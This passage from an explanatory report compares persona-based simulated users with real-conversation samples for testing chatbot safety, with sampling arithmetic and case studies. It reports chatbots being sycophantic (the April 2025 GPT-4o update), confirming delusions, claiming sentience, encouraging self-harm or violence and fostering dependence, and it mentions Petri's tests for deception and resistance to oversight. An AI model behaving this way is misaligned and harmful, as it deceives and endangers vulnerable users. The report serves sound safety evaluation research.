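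Interviews also reduced flattening. Simulated answers varied 70% as much as human answers when based on demographic facts, and 87% as much when based on interviews and surveys. The interviews could be shorter, because a random fifth of each transcript still gave 67.1% accuracy.

There are two reasons for caution about using this method in persona tests. First, interviews did not improve predictions of what participants did in games played for real money, and testers care about what users do. Second, Park and colleagues simulated the same individuals they had interviewed, whereas testers who merge several interviews into one persona may lose the differences that made the interviews useful.

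A much simpler change is to rewrite the prompt. Lutz and colleagues compared instructions such as "Think of a Hispanic woman" with an interview format, in which a made-up interviewer asks about gender and ethnicity and the persona answers. Given English prompts with the "Think of" wording, one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas mainly in another language. With the interview format, it wrote none of them that way.

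Using a surname instead of naming the ethnic group also reduced stereotyping. Wang and colleagues found that names usually brought simulated Black Americans closer to how Black participants described themselves. But names have associations of their own, and one model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", who was meant to be a Black American, as a Parisian. Surnames also can't replace labels for traits they don't signal, such as poor eyesight.

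### Describing behaviour instead of identity

Testers can also leave out the label and describe what the user does. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) recommends basing a persona's traits on the person's situation. A tester might write that Joan enlarges text to three times its normal size and can't read words inside pictures, without calling her elderly or disabled.

Wang and colleagues found that demographic labels are unnecessary if the aim is only to get varied answers. In most of the models they tested, random personas with pets and favourite meals produced at least as much variety as personas based on age, race or gender. Star signs also worked well with one model.

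*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) defined personas by how they write. The researchers set levels from "none" to "high" for eight features, including hedging, politeness and message length, and compared these personas with ordinary character descriptions in 4,103 customer service conversations. With most models, the style-based personas were easier to tell apart and followed their intended style more closely, but they did not necessarily sound natural.

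A specialist set the levels by hand for the eight personas, which included a "Technophobe" and a "Social Chatterbox". Precise instructions can make a stereotype more consistent without making it more accurate. Measuring the levels in real users' messages would be better, and *SimulatorArena* got good results from profiles based on real conversations.

Leaving a group's label out of a prompt can also result in few people from that group in the output. When Sojib's team asked for stories about "a person", the median protagonist was 30. Only 6% were aged 40 to 59, and 15 of 198 were 60 or older. Testers who want older users therefore have to ask for them or describe something that implies their age.

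### Several personas, and a second opinion

Using several different personas per group makes flattening less likely. The 72 personas in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), for example, include some that fit the stereotype of their occupation, some that defy it and some that are neutral. A similar set for older people with poor eyesight could include a retired accountant who has used a screen reader for decades and a man diagnosed last month. If the chatbot fails only with the most stereotypical persona, the stereotype may be causing the failure.

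A set of personas doesn't show how many real people resemble each one, and its variety depends on what its makers can imagine. Muller and Seaborn, in *Stepford Twins and Potemkin Engineering*, object that designers learn nothing from synthetic users beyond what they put into them. The objection is too strong for a persona test, since the chatbot's replies can still surprise the designers, but it is a fair warning about the user's side of the conversation.

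Members of the group a persona stands for can catch false traits and outsiders' assumptions that its makers would miss. Seven people with vision impairments helped design *VIP-Sim* (2025), a program that shows designers what a screen looks like with symptoms such as a missing part of the visual field. Most of them felt it could reproduce their own symptoms, but there were doubts about whether it represented other people's. People who review a persona likewise know their own lives, but a handful of them can't vouch for the whole group.

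The people a persona stands for may also disagree about what counts as a stereotype. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026) reports interviews with 12 users of AI companions about chatbots with racial identities. Participants differed over which portrayals were stereotypical, and some disliked overt signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive replies. Settling such disagreements by majority vote would be a mistake, because it would again treat the group as uniform. Testers could instead keep the conflicting portrayals as separate personas.

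### Small groups disappear in averages

Even if personas are prone to stereotyping, replacing them with a representative sample can hide failures that affect a small group, because the group has little effect on the overall result when everyone is weighted equally. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users see as poorly as Joan. The chatbot fails 50% of them and 2% of everyone else, for an overall failure rate of 2.48%. A new version fails 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. The overall rate falls to 1.79%, so the company reports an improvement.

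Calculating a separate rate for the group helps only if the sample includes enough of its members. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain about ten of them. If the chatbot failed three of those ten, the true failure rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of users, the sample would have a 37% chance of including nobody.

Usage samples also seldom record who has poor eyesight, and they lose people who stop using the chatbot because they find it unusable. They miss people who have never been online, 37% of the world's population according to Wang and colleagues. Personas don't easily make up for that absence, because a language model's training data contains little that those people wrote.

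A persona like Joan at least makes someone check how the chatbot treats people with poor eyesight. But a company may wrongly take a pass with Joan as proof that the chatbot treats them well. Chen advises using personas to find possible barriers and then testing with people who have the relevant need. Ten people who use screen readers are too few to establish a precise failure rate, but they can quickly tell a company whether its tables are readable.

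## How can a test cover rare, severe cases and still say how common they are?

Testers can keep a small group from being lost in an average by sampling its conversations at a much higher rate than others, then weighting the results by the group's true share. To do this, they need to know the group's size and test conversations that its real members had. If they use personas instead, the weights correct for the group's size but not for mistakes in the personas.

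### How many conversations does it take?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations misses it entirely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations, testers therefore need about 3,000 conversations. Sheahan and Carroll make the same calculation for their 100,000 WildChat conversations, which are enough for a failure with a true rate of about 0.003%. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would take 30 million.

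Conversely, if a sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use this "rule of three" for side effects not seen in a trial, and they can apply it to a subgroup, such as one age group, by setting *n* to the subgroup's size. If testers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the overall rate is probably below 0.03%. But if only 15 of those conversations came from people in crisis, the failure rate for that group could still be nearly 20%.

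Measuring how often a failure occurs takes more data than seeing it once. If a sample contains ten failures, the average for samples of that size could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18. Williams and colleagues relied on ten examples rather than one to reveal a new type of failure, so their 700,000 conversations had about the same detection threshold as Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated persona tests. SIM-VAIL ran each pairing of a simulated user and a chatbot three times. A failure would have to occur in 63% of a pairing's conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three runs.

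### Sampling the rare group separately

Suppose people in crisis account for 0.15% of a chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot fails in 10% of them. In all other conversations, it fails 0.01% of the time. Weighting each stratum's failure rate *rₖ* by its share of conversations *wₖ*, as with a participant sample, gives an overall rate of

*R* = Σ *wₖ* × *rₖ* = 0.0015 × 10% + 0.9985 × 0.01% ≈ 0.025%

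The crisis group accounts for about 60% of all failures, but testers would learn little about it from a random sample. In 10,000 random conversations, about 15 would come from the group, and there is a 22% chance that the sample would include none of its failures. If testers instead drew 200 conversations from the group, they would see about 20 failures, enough to estimate that its failure rate is between roughly 7% and 15%.

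The overall rate would still be hard to measure, because the other 40% of failures are scattered among the remaining conversations. A random 10,000 of those would contain one failure on average. A company that wants a precise overall rate needs a large ordinary sample as well. If it only wants to know whether a new model treats people in crisis better, the 200 conversations are much more useful.

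Testers also have to keep the two samples separate until they apply the weights. If they added the 200 crisis conversations to the random 10,000, they would find about 22 failures in 10,200 conversations, or 0.22%, almost nine times the true rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from long-running real conversations, avoids this mistake. It includes extra messages chosen because they seemed to require memory of earlier ones, but it calculates every rate that describes ordinary traffic from a proportional sample alone.

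### How large are the groups?

The weights have to come from real use. OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Testers need the column that uses the same unit as their failure rate. If a chatbot fails in 10% of messages that show suicidal thoughts, the weight is the share of messages, 0.05%. Using the share of users would triple the group's estimated contribution to the overall failure rate. The invented example used a share of conversations, which neither column gives.

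The two suicide figures are also defined differently. The share of users includes only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts as well. The three groups of users overlap, so adding their shares to get 0.37% would count some people more than once. These shares cover a single week, and the share over a year would be higher if different people are in crisis at different times.

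OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the figures for such rare events. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and software catches 90% of these messages but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 0.109% of all messages, or about 11 times the true share.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a standard correction for this problem, which they face when measuring rule-breaking content on Pinterest:

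true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here *c* is the share of real cases that the software catches and *f* is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. In the example, the formula recovers the true share of 0.01%. But if the testers had estimated *f* as 0.105% instead of 0.1%, they would have got 0.0044%, less than half the true share.

The failure rate within a group is also uncertain. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. So two panels of experts could find different failure rates in the same 200 conversations.

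### When a persona replaces the group

Suppose testers have no access to real crisis conversations and use a persona instead. The chatbot fails in 30% of the persona's conversations, although it fails only 10% of real people in crisis. The crisis group's estimated contribution to the overall failure rate then triples from 0.015% to 0.045%, which raises the estimated overall rate from 0.025% to 0.055%. More runs would make the persona's 30% figure more precise but no closer to 10%. A persona that is too easy to help would make the estimates too low.

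*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) acknowledges this limit, describing SIM-VAIL's simulated users as built to stress-test chatbots and "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". Multiplying a SIM-VAIL result by OpenAI's figure for the share of users with signs of psychosis would therefore give a number that looks precise but means little.

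Testers could try to calibrate persona results against real use. If one version of a chatbot fails with 30% of personas and 10% of real users, they could divide the persona failure rate by three for later versions. That assumes the ratio stays constant, which seems optimistic. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures involving emotional reliance became less common in OpenAI's tests with simulated users but more common in real use. Testers would need to check the ratio against real conversations after each major update.

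### Weighting by the chance of selection

With importance weighting, testers can give each conversation its own chance of selection instead of dividing conversations into fixed groups. They choose risky conversations more often and count each failure as 1 divided by that conversation's chance of selection.

Suppose a company has a million conversations and its software marks 1,500 as high-risk. Reviewers select a fifth of these and a hundredth of the rest, about 10,300 conversations. They count each failure in a high-risk conversation as 5 and each failure elsewhere as 100. With the failure rates from the earlier example, they would find about 30 failures in the high-risk conversations and one among the rest, for an estimate of 30 × 5 + 1 × 100 = 250 failures, or 0.025% of all conversations.

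The single ordinary failure accounts for 100 of the 250. If the reviewers had found none, their estimate would drop to 150, and if they had found two, it would rise to 350. Such unequal weights can make an estimate unstable even when it is right on average.

Pinterest has used importance weighting every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues set each post's chance of selection based on how often people viewed it and a model's risk score. Every post has some chance, even if it has no score. A language model then judges whether each selected post breaks the rules. The risk score affects only which posts they select, so a poor score widens the margin of error without biasing the estimate.

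This minimum chance is essential because if Pinterest never selected low-scoring posts, no weight could account for the violations among them. In the example of a million conversations, reviewing only those marked high-risk would give an estimate of 150 failures, however many of the 1,500 the reviewers read. Hand-written personas have the same limitation, because situations their writers didn't consider have no chance of being selected.

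In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They had a language model screen 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and it flagged 800 as possibly mentioning suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of these, and clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344. In three of those conversations, a user mentioned self-harm but received no crisis resources.

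Ash's three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations and 0.38% of those flagged, but both totals include conversations without genuine risk. The psychologists found genuine risk in 80 of the conversations they reviewed. If the 456 caught by the software were genuine too, Ash failed in 3 of 536 conversations with genuine risk, or 0.56%.

Stamatis and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, since nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the model hadn't flagged. They could have reduced this uncertainty by having psychologists review a random sample of those conversations. But even if a sample of 1,000 had contained no failures, the 95% upper bound would still be about 58 failures among the 19,200, by the rule of three.

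Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of weighting to deployment simulation so that it can estimate rarer failures. They note that the simulation would still miss dangers from a new model's abilities if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use them.

### Rare replies to the same message

A chatbot can also answer a dangerous message safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), researchers sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers generated 10,000 replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests.

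To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful reply *x* by

*P*(original model writes *x*) / *P*(altered model writes *x*)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular failing reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. The altered model must be able to write every reply the original could, for the same reason that Pinterest gives every post a chance of selection.

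The method estimates the risk from one exact message. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one of Bridget's messages would be a poor guide to the risk for a girl who phrases the question differently. Outsiders also can't usually alter the internal activity of a commercial chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving the model unaltered and generating more continuations of partial replies that seem to be heading toward a failure. The paper describes this field as still at an early stage.

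Another option is to extrapolate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test message is to cause a failure and tracks how this probability rises among the riskiest messages. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 messages cause a failure with probability 10⁻⁴ or more, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³ or more. The negative exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold step, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The riskiest 1 in 100,000 messages would then cause a failure at least 2% of the time.

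The team used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the test messages come from the same distribution as the real ones, but invented messages may not.

### From turns to users

A rate that sounds tiny per turn can be substantial for a heavy user. If a chatbot fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns, a user with 1,000 turns has a

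1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

chance of meeting at least one failure. This assumes that every turn is independent and equally risky. If the risk varies from turn to turn, Jones and colleagues give the more general formula 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), where *pᵢ* is the risk in turn *i*.

But risk also varies between people. Imagine 1,000 users with 1,000 turns each and a total of 100 failures. The failures could affect all users equally or only ten vulnerable ones:

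| | Equal risk for everyone | Only ten users at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 turns | 10 | 10 |
| Users who meet at least one failure | About 95 | 10 |
| Average failures per affected user | About 1 | 10 |

When the failures are concentrated, far fewer people are affected, but they are affected repeatedly. One careless reassurance may do little harm to a user with OCD, but ten could strengthen the habit of asking for more. The 9.5% figure would be wrong for everyone, because the ten vulnerable users would almost certainly encounter a failure and the other 990 never would.

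A sample is also less informative when many of its turns come from the same users. Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis. If testers collect 10,000 turns from only 100 users, there is an 86% chance that none of them is in crisis. The rule of three would then give false reassurance, because the turns are not independent. If each turn came from a different user, the sample would include about 15 users in crisis. But testers need many turns from each user to find out how often the same person meets repeated failures.

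### Building personas from real data

Personas based on real conversations can reduce the error that remains after weighting. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used chat histories from 22 people, each covering at least six months. They combined each history with two levels of health knowledge, six everyday tones and six tones for discussing health, which produced 22 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 1,584 personas. Each persona held 60 simulated sessions with an assistant that could remember earlier ones. Halfway through, the researchers inserted a scripted crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, except in the control conversations.

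The assistant often recommended steps the user was not ready for, especially when recovery had stalled. It rarely gave plainly bad advice but frequently failed to follow up or help plan what to do next. A test that scored one reply at a time could easily miss these omissions. It is also hard to collect real records of conversations that last months and have a crisis in the middle.

In a blind check, reviewers judged 87.9% of simulated messages and 88.0% of real ones faithful to the persona. This is evidence that the personas' everyday messages are realistic, but not that the donors would have behaved this way in a crisis, since the crises were scripted. The 14,256 simulations are also based on just 22 people. The researchers chose how often users who returned to the crisis would follow each course, such as 50% for recovery and 20% for stalled progress. Any average over these courses depends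 on those percentages, just as *R* depends on *wₖ*.

Two other studies use different evidence for their personas. For *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical chatbots, local experts in Kenya and India compared the personas' phrasing and circumstances with samples of earlier conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) bases 30 personas on 40 news reports, court filings, clinical cases and other accounts of people whose delusions developed or worsened while they used chatbots. Such accounts are useful for designing severe scenarios, but they can't supply the weights, because cases reach courts and newspapers when something has gone badly wrong.

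Some researchers instead try to make a whole set of personas match a population. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) builds personas from people's social media histories, then aligns the set with real population distributions. It reports that existing persona sets differ substantially from real populations. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has a model write a persona from a person's behavioural record and guess traits such as age, religion and income. For each demographic group, it keeps the 30 personas that the model most confidently places in that group. This could favour people who fit the model's stereotype of the group.

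Matching a set of personas perfectly to a national census would not solve the problem of rare cases. A census counts 16-year-olds but doesn't record how many are in crisis or what they tell a chatbot. A proportional set would also contain few rare cases, if any. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, a set of 1,000 personas drawn in proportion has about a 50% chance of including none of them.

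### Continuing real conversations

Anthropic tests its Claude models on real conversations instead of inventing users. The model writes the next reply in a conversation about suicide, self-harm or another mental health struggle. These conversations are chosen to be difficult, unlike those in deployment simulation. Users shared them through a feedback button, and older Claude models had sometimes handled them badly. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

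Anthropic also tested the models on invented single messages and on multi-turn scenarios:

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations, continued | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models perform almost the same on single messages but very differently on real conversations. Anthropic says the real-conversation test measures whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning, so Opus 4.5's 9% failure rate on that test is not its failure rate with distressed users. People who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic ran the tests without the instructions that Claude normally receives in its app.

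The 9% therefore can't serve as *rₖ* in the formula for the overall rate. To get a usable figure, Anthropic would have to sample sensitive conversations from its logs with known probabilities, whether or not the user had pressed the button. It would also have to include the opening messages of those conversations, so that the new model sometimes responded before an older one had made a mistake.

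## Which approach finds the harms that matter in deployment?

Nobody has shown whether persona tests or samples of real conversations are better at finding the harms that occur after a chatbot is released. No published study appears to have run both on the same system and checked the findings against an independent record of harm, so the evidence is indirect. Persona tests reveal many of the same patterns as real conversations, but journalists had usually reported the harms before the tests found them. In one well-documented case, an update did well in a trial with real users, but OpenAI withdrew it days after releasing it.

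### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair comparison, two teams with equal budgets would test a model before its release, one using personas and the other using a usage sample. Each team would write down the harms it expected. After the release, a separate group would document what happened to users, using evidence that neither team had produced, such as complaints, hospital records, court filings and interviews.

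A predicted harm that occurs is a hit, and one that doesn't is a false alarm. A harm that occurs without a team having predicted it is a miss for that team. Suppose the separate group documents ten kinds of harm:

| | Persona tests | Usage sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm predicted | 12 | 7 |
| Hits | 6 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 2 |
| Misses | 4 | 5 |

In this invented example, the persona tests find 60% of the harms, but half of their warnings are false. The usage sample finds 50%, and only two of its seven warnings are false. A company that can investigate only a few warnings might prefer the usage sample, unless only the persona tests predicted a harm that killed someone.

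False alarms would be hard to count. A company that learns of a failure before release will usually fix it, so the harm never occurs and a correct warning looks like a false one. Some harms also go unreported. Researchers could avoid the first problem by testing an old model whose record in deployment is already known, but the people writing the personas would have to be unaware of it.

Both teams would also have to test the product people actually use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a simulated user discuss conspiracies, grand theories and signs of psychosis with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran 20-turn conversations from 14 opening prompts, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand.

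GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, the result reversed. A persona test run through the API could therefore disagree with a study of ChatGPT logs even if both were accurate.

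### Frequent harms and severe harms

A harm can matter because it affects many people or because it is devastating for a few. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Severe potential to distort beliefs, which includes confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

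A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 53% chance of including at least one of these severe cases, but the full 1.5 million should contain more than 1,000 of them, enough to study what they have in common. A company with this much traffic can find some quite serious harms by sampling usage.

The most dangerous replies are much rarer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, were psychologically harmed by using chatbots. One of them had died by suicide. Among 391,562 messages, the researchers confirmed 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10% of those cases, or roughly seven.

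The chatbots wrote about 175,000 of the messages, so this was one reply in 25,000, even among people selected because they had been harmed. Such replies would presumably be much rarer in ordinary traffic. Testers using personas can start from a suicidal message and examine only what follows, which gives them a large advantage in finding this kind of failure.

### The closest study so far

Stamatis and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. They audited 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash and also ran four published test sets on it, including one made up of CCDH's prompts. Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of CCDH's prompts, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models.

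The audit had found three failures. The current version of the study also includes a blinded review of 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. Clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six.

These results can't be scored as correct or incorrect predictions, because the prompts tested whether Ash gave harmful information, while the audit checked whether it offered crisis resources. The audit also looked only at suicide and self-harm, where Ash did best on CCDH's prompts (0.4% harmful). It could not show whether Ash's answers on its worst subjects, drugs (9.9%) and eating disorders (8.4%), had affected anyone. Two of the other test sets were too easy to predict anything, since every model scored close to 100%.

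Reading real conversations revealed a case that few persona writers would think of. One user had invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and the level of danger, and Ash's safety software did not react to later messages written only in that code.

### Two rankings that agree

Sampled conversations and invented scenarios can produce almost the same ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies write new replies to 10,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of failures to look for. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that SIM-VAIL also uses. Petri's invented conversations are meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to human oversight.

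Eleven models had both kinds of score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The rankings would differ by this much if one model moved two places and the others kept their order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement, but don't know which is right. Models may have a general safety trait that appears both in everyday chats and in extreme situations. If so, a cheap test on old public conversations would provide some evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Alternatively, ordinary failures may largely determine Petri's overall scores. A model that invents facts or complies too readily will do so in Petri's scenarios too, which will worsen its score even if it never tries to escape oversight. The agreement would then show only that both tests measure general quality.

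The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve with each generation of models will tend to agree. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test. Some points on the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. A wrong guess could have made the agreement look stronger or weaker than it is.

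Agreement on rankings does not show that two tests find the same harms. Suppose one test measures only invented facts and another only encouragement of delusions:

| Model | Replies with invented facts | Replies that encourage delusions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 9% |
| B | 20% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 3% |

The rankings match perfectly, although neither test can detect the failure that the other measures. Either test would be enough to choose the safest of the three models, but a company would need both to find out what was wrong with model C.

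### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks:

- **Offline evaluations**, which use prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good.
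- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users. Their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it.
- **Hands-on testing** by the company's own experts produced a vague warning. Some testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers were uneasy but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

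The A/B test was the check most like a representative test, since real users brought their own conversations to the model. Its main weakness was that it measured users' approval, which is a poor test for sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with. A larger sample would only have measured that approval more precisely. Claude's users later showed the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

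OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it thinks this helped weaken the training signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial then used the same kind of rating to judge the result.

The testers' unease supports using human judgement, but hand testing is not the same as persona testing. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who chatted with the model to see how it felt to use. OpenAI's account does not describe them playing a particular user, such as a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, or following set scenarios that would have let them compare the new version with the old.

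A persona test might have caught the problem, since a simulated user who wants approval for stopping their medication could easily expose a sycophantic model. But someone would have had to write that persona and count agreement as a failure. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. The update could have passed a persona test that checked only for helpline numbers.

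Replaying old conversations might also have caught the sycophancy, since flattery is often visible in a single reply, but only if a grader tested for it or an automated audit detected it. Even the 20 types of failure that Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4 do not include sycophancy itself, although the categories for mental health and emotional reliance cover some of its worst effects.

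OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Do real conversations show the same patterns?

The overlap is clearest for delusions. In SIM-VAIL, chatbots were riskiest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that agrees that a user's neighbours are watching them. Anthropic's study found groups of real conversations that closely fit this description, in which Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised surveillance, or confirmed that users were prophets or gods.

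Both studies also found that such conversations tended to get worse. In most of the groups where Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Real users therefore put some of the same pressure on chatbots as simulated users do.

The histories collected by Moore and colleagues contain the same mixture of flattery and false belief. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Emotional dependence, another of SIM-VAIL's riskiest themes, was also prominent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages.

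Real conversations also contained harms that SIM-VAIL wasn't designed to find. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and later regretted it. Others accepted its verdict that someone they knew was a narcissist or an abuser. These conversations usually didn't escalate, because users came back for the next message or verdict. ImpactBench, a later persona test, does check whether chatbots make users' decisions for them.

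Violence towards others was another gap. SIM-VAIL did not let its simulated users ask for step-by-step help with violence, and the tests with teenage personas focused on dangers to the user. In the real chat histories, Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged the thoughts in a third, though one passage of the paper gives the second figure as 17%.

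Some behaviour also carried over from one conversation to another. One user had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. A persona test that starts each conversation afresh would miss this.

Neither study shows how often chatbots cause harm. Sharma's team mostly measured the potential for harm, and found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. That is probably an underestimate, because people who are misled may never say so to the chatbot. Moore's team had no comparison group, so the same flattery might be almost as common in the chats of people who come to no harm.

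The 19 histories are real but not representative, because many came through a support group and some belonged to people whose stories had already been in the news. Like a persona test, they concentrate on severe cases, but here someone was actually harmed. Much of what researchers know about these cases comes from victims and families who came forward, and neither a persona test nor a random sample can replace their accounts.

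### Which came first?

Researchers using persona tests described many of these patterns before the large studies of real conversations did, but after the press had reported cases of harm. In 2024, the media covered the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.ai. CCDH, Clark, and Brewster's team did not publish their tests with invented teenagers until 2025.

The order was similar for delusions. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025 on people whom ChatGPT had drawn into conspiracy theories. That month, Moore, Grabb and colleagues presented a conference paper showing that chatbots could encourage delusional thinking in therapy-like exchanges. Kirgis and colleagues describe a few isolated reports of harm as having become a flood by then. *Spiral-Bench*, a test in which a simulated user leads chatbots towards delusions, produced its first results that summer. The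 studies by Sharma's and Moore's teams followed in January and March 2026.

The people who designed these tests could have learned about the harms from the news, so finding the same patterns in real conversations does not prove that the designers could have predicted them. It does show that simulated users can reproduce a known harm well enough to compare chatbots. Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much undesirable behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website. Persona tests were also quick to produce, while the studies of real conversations needed either a company's private data or months of recruiting people willing to share their chats.

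Judging by publication dates may undervalue usage samples, since companies can find a problem in their own logs without disclosing it. With the help of user feedback, OpenAI took only about three days after release to recognise that its update was sycophantic, but people had been using it all weekend by then.

### Harm that builds over many turns

In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply, which appears to be a serious weakness if harm builds up over time, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy when they simulated several turns.

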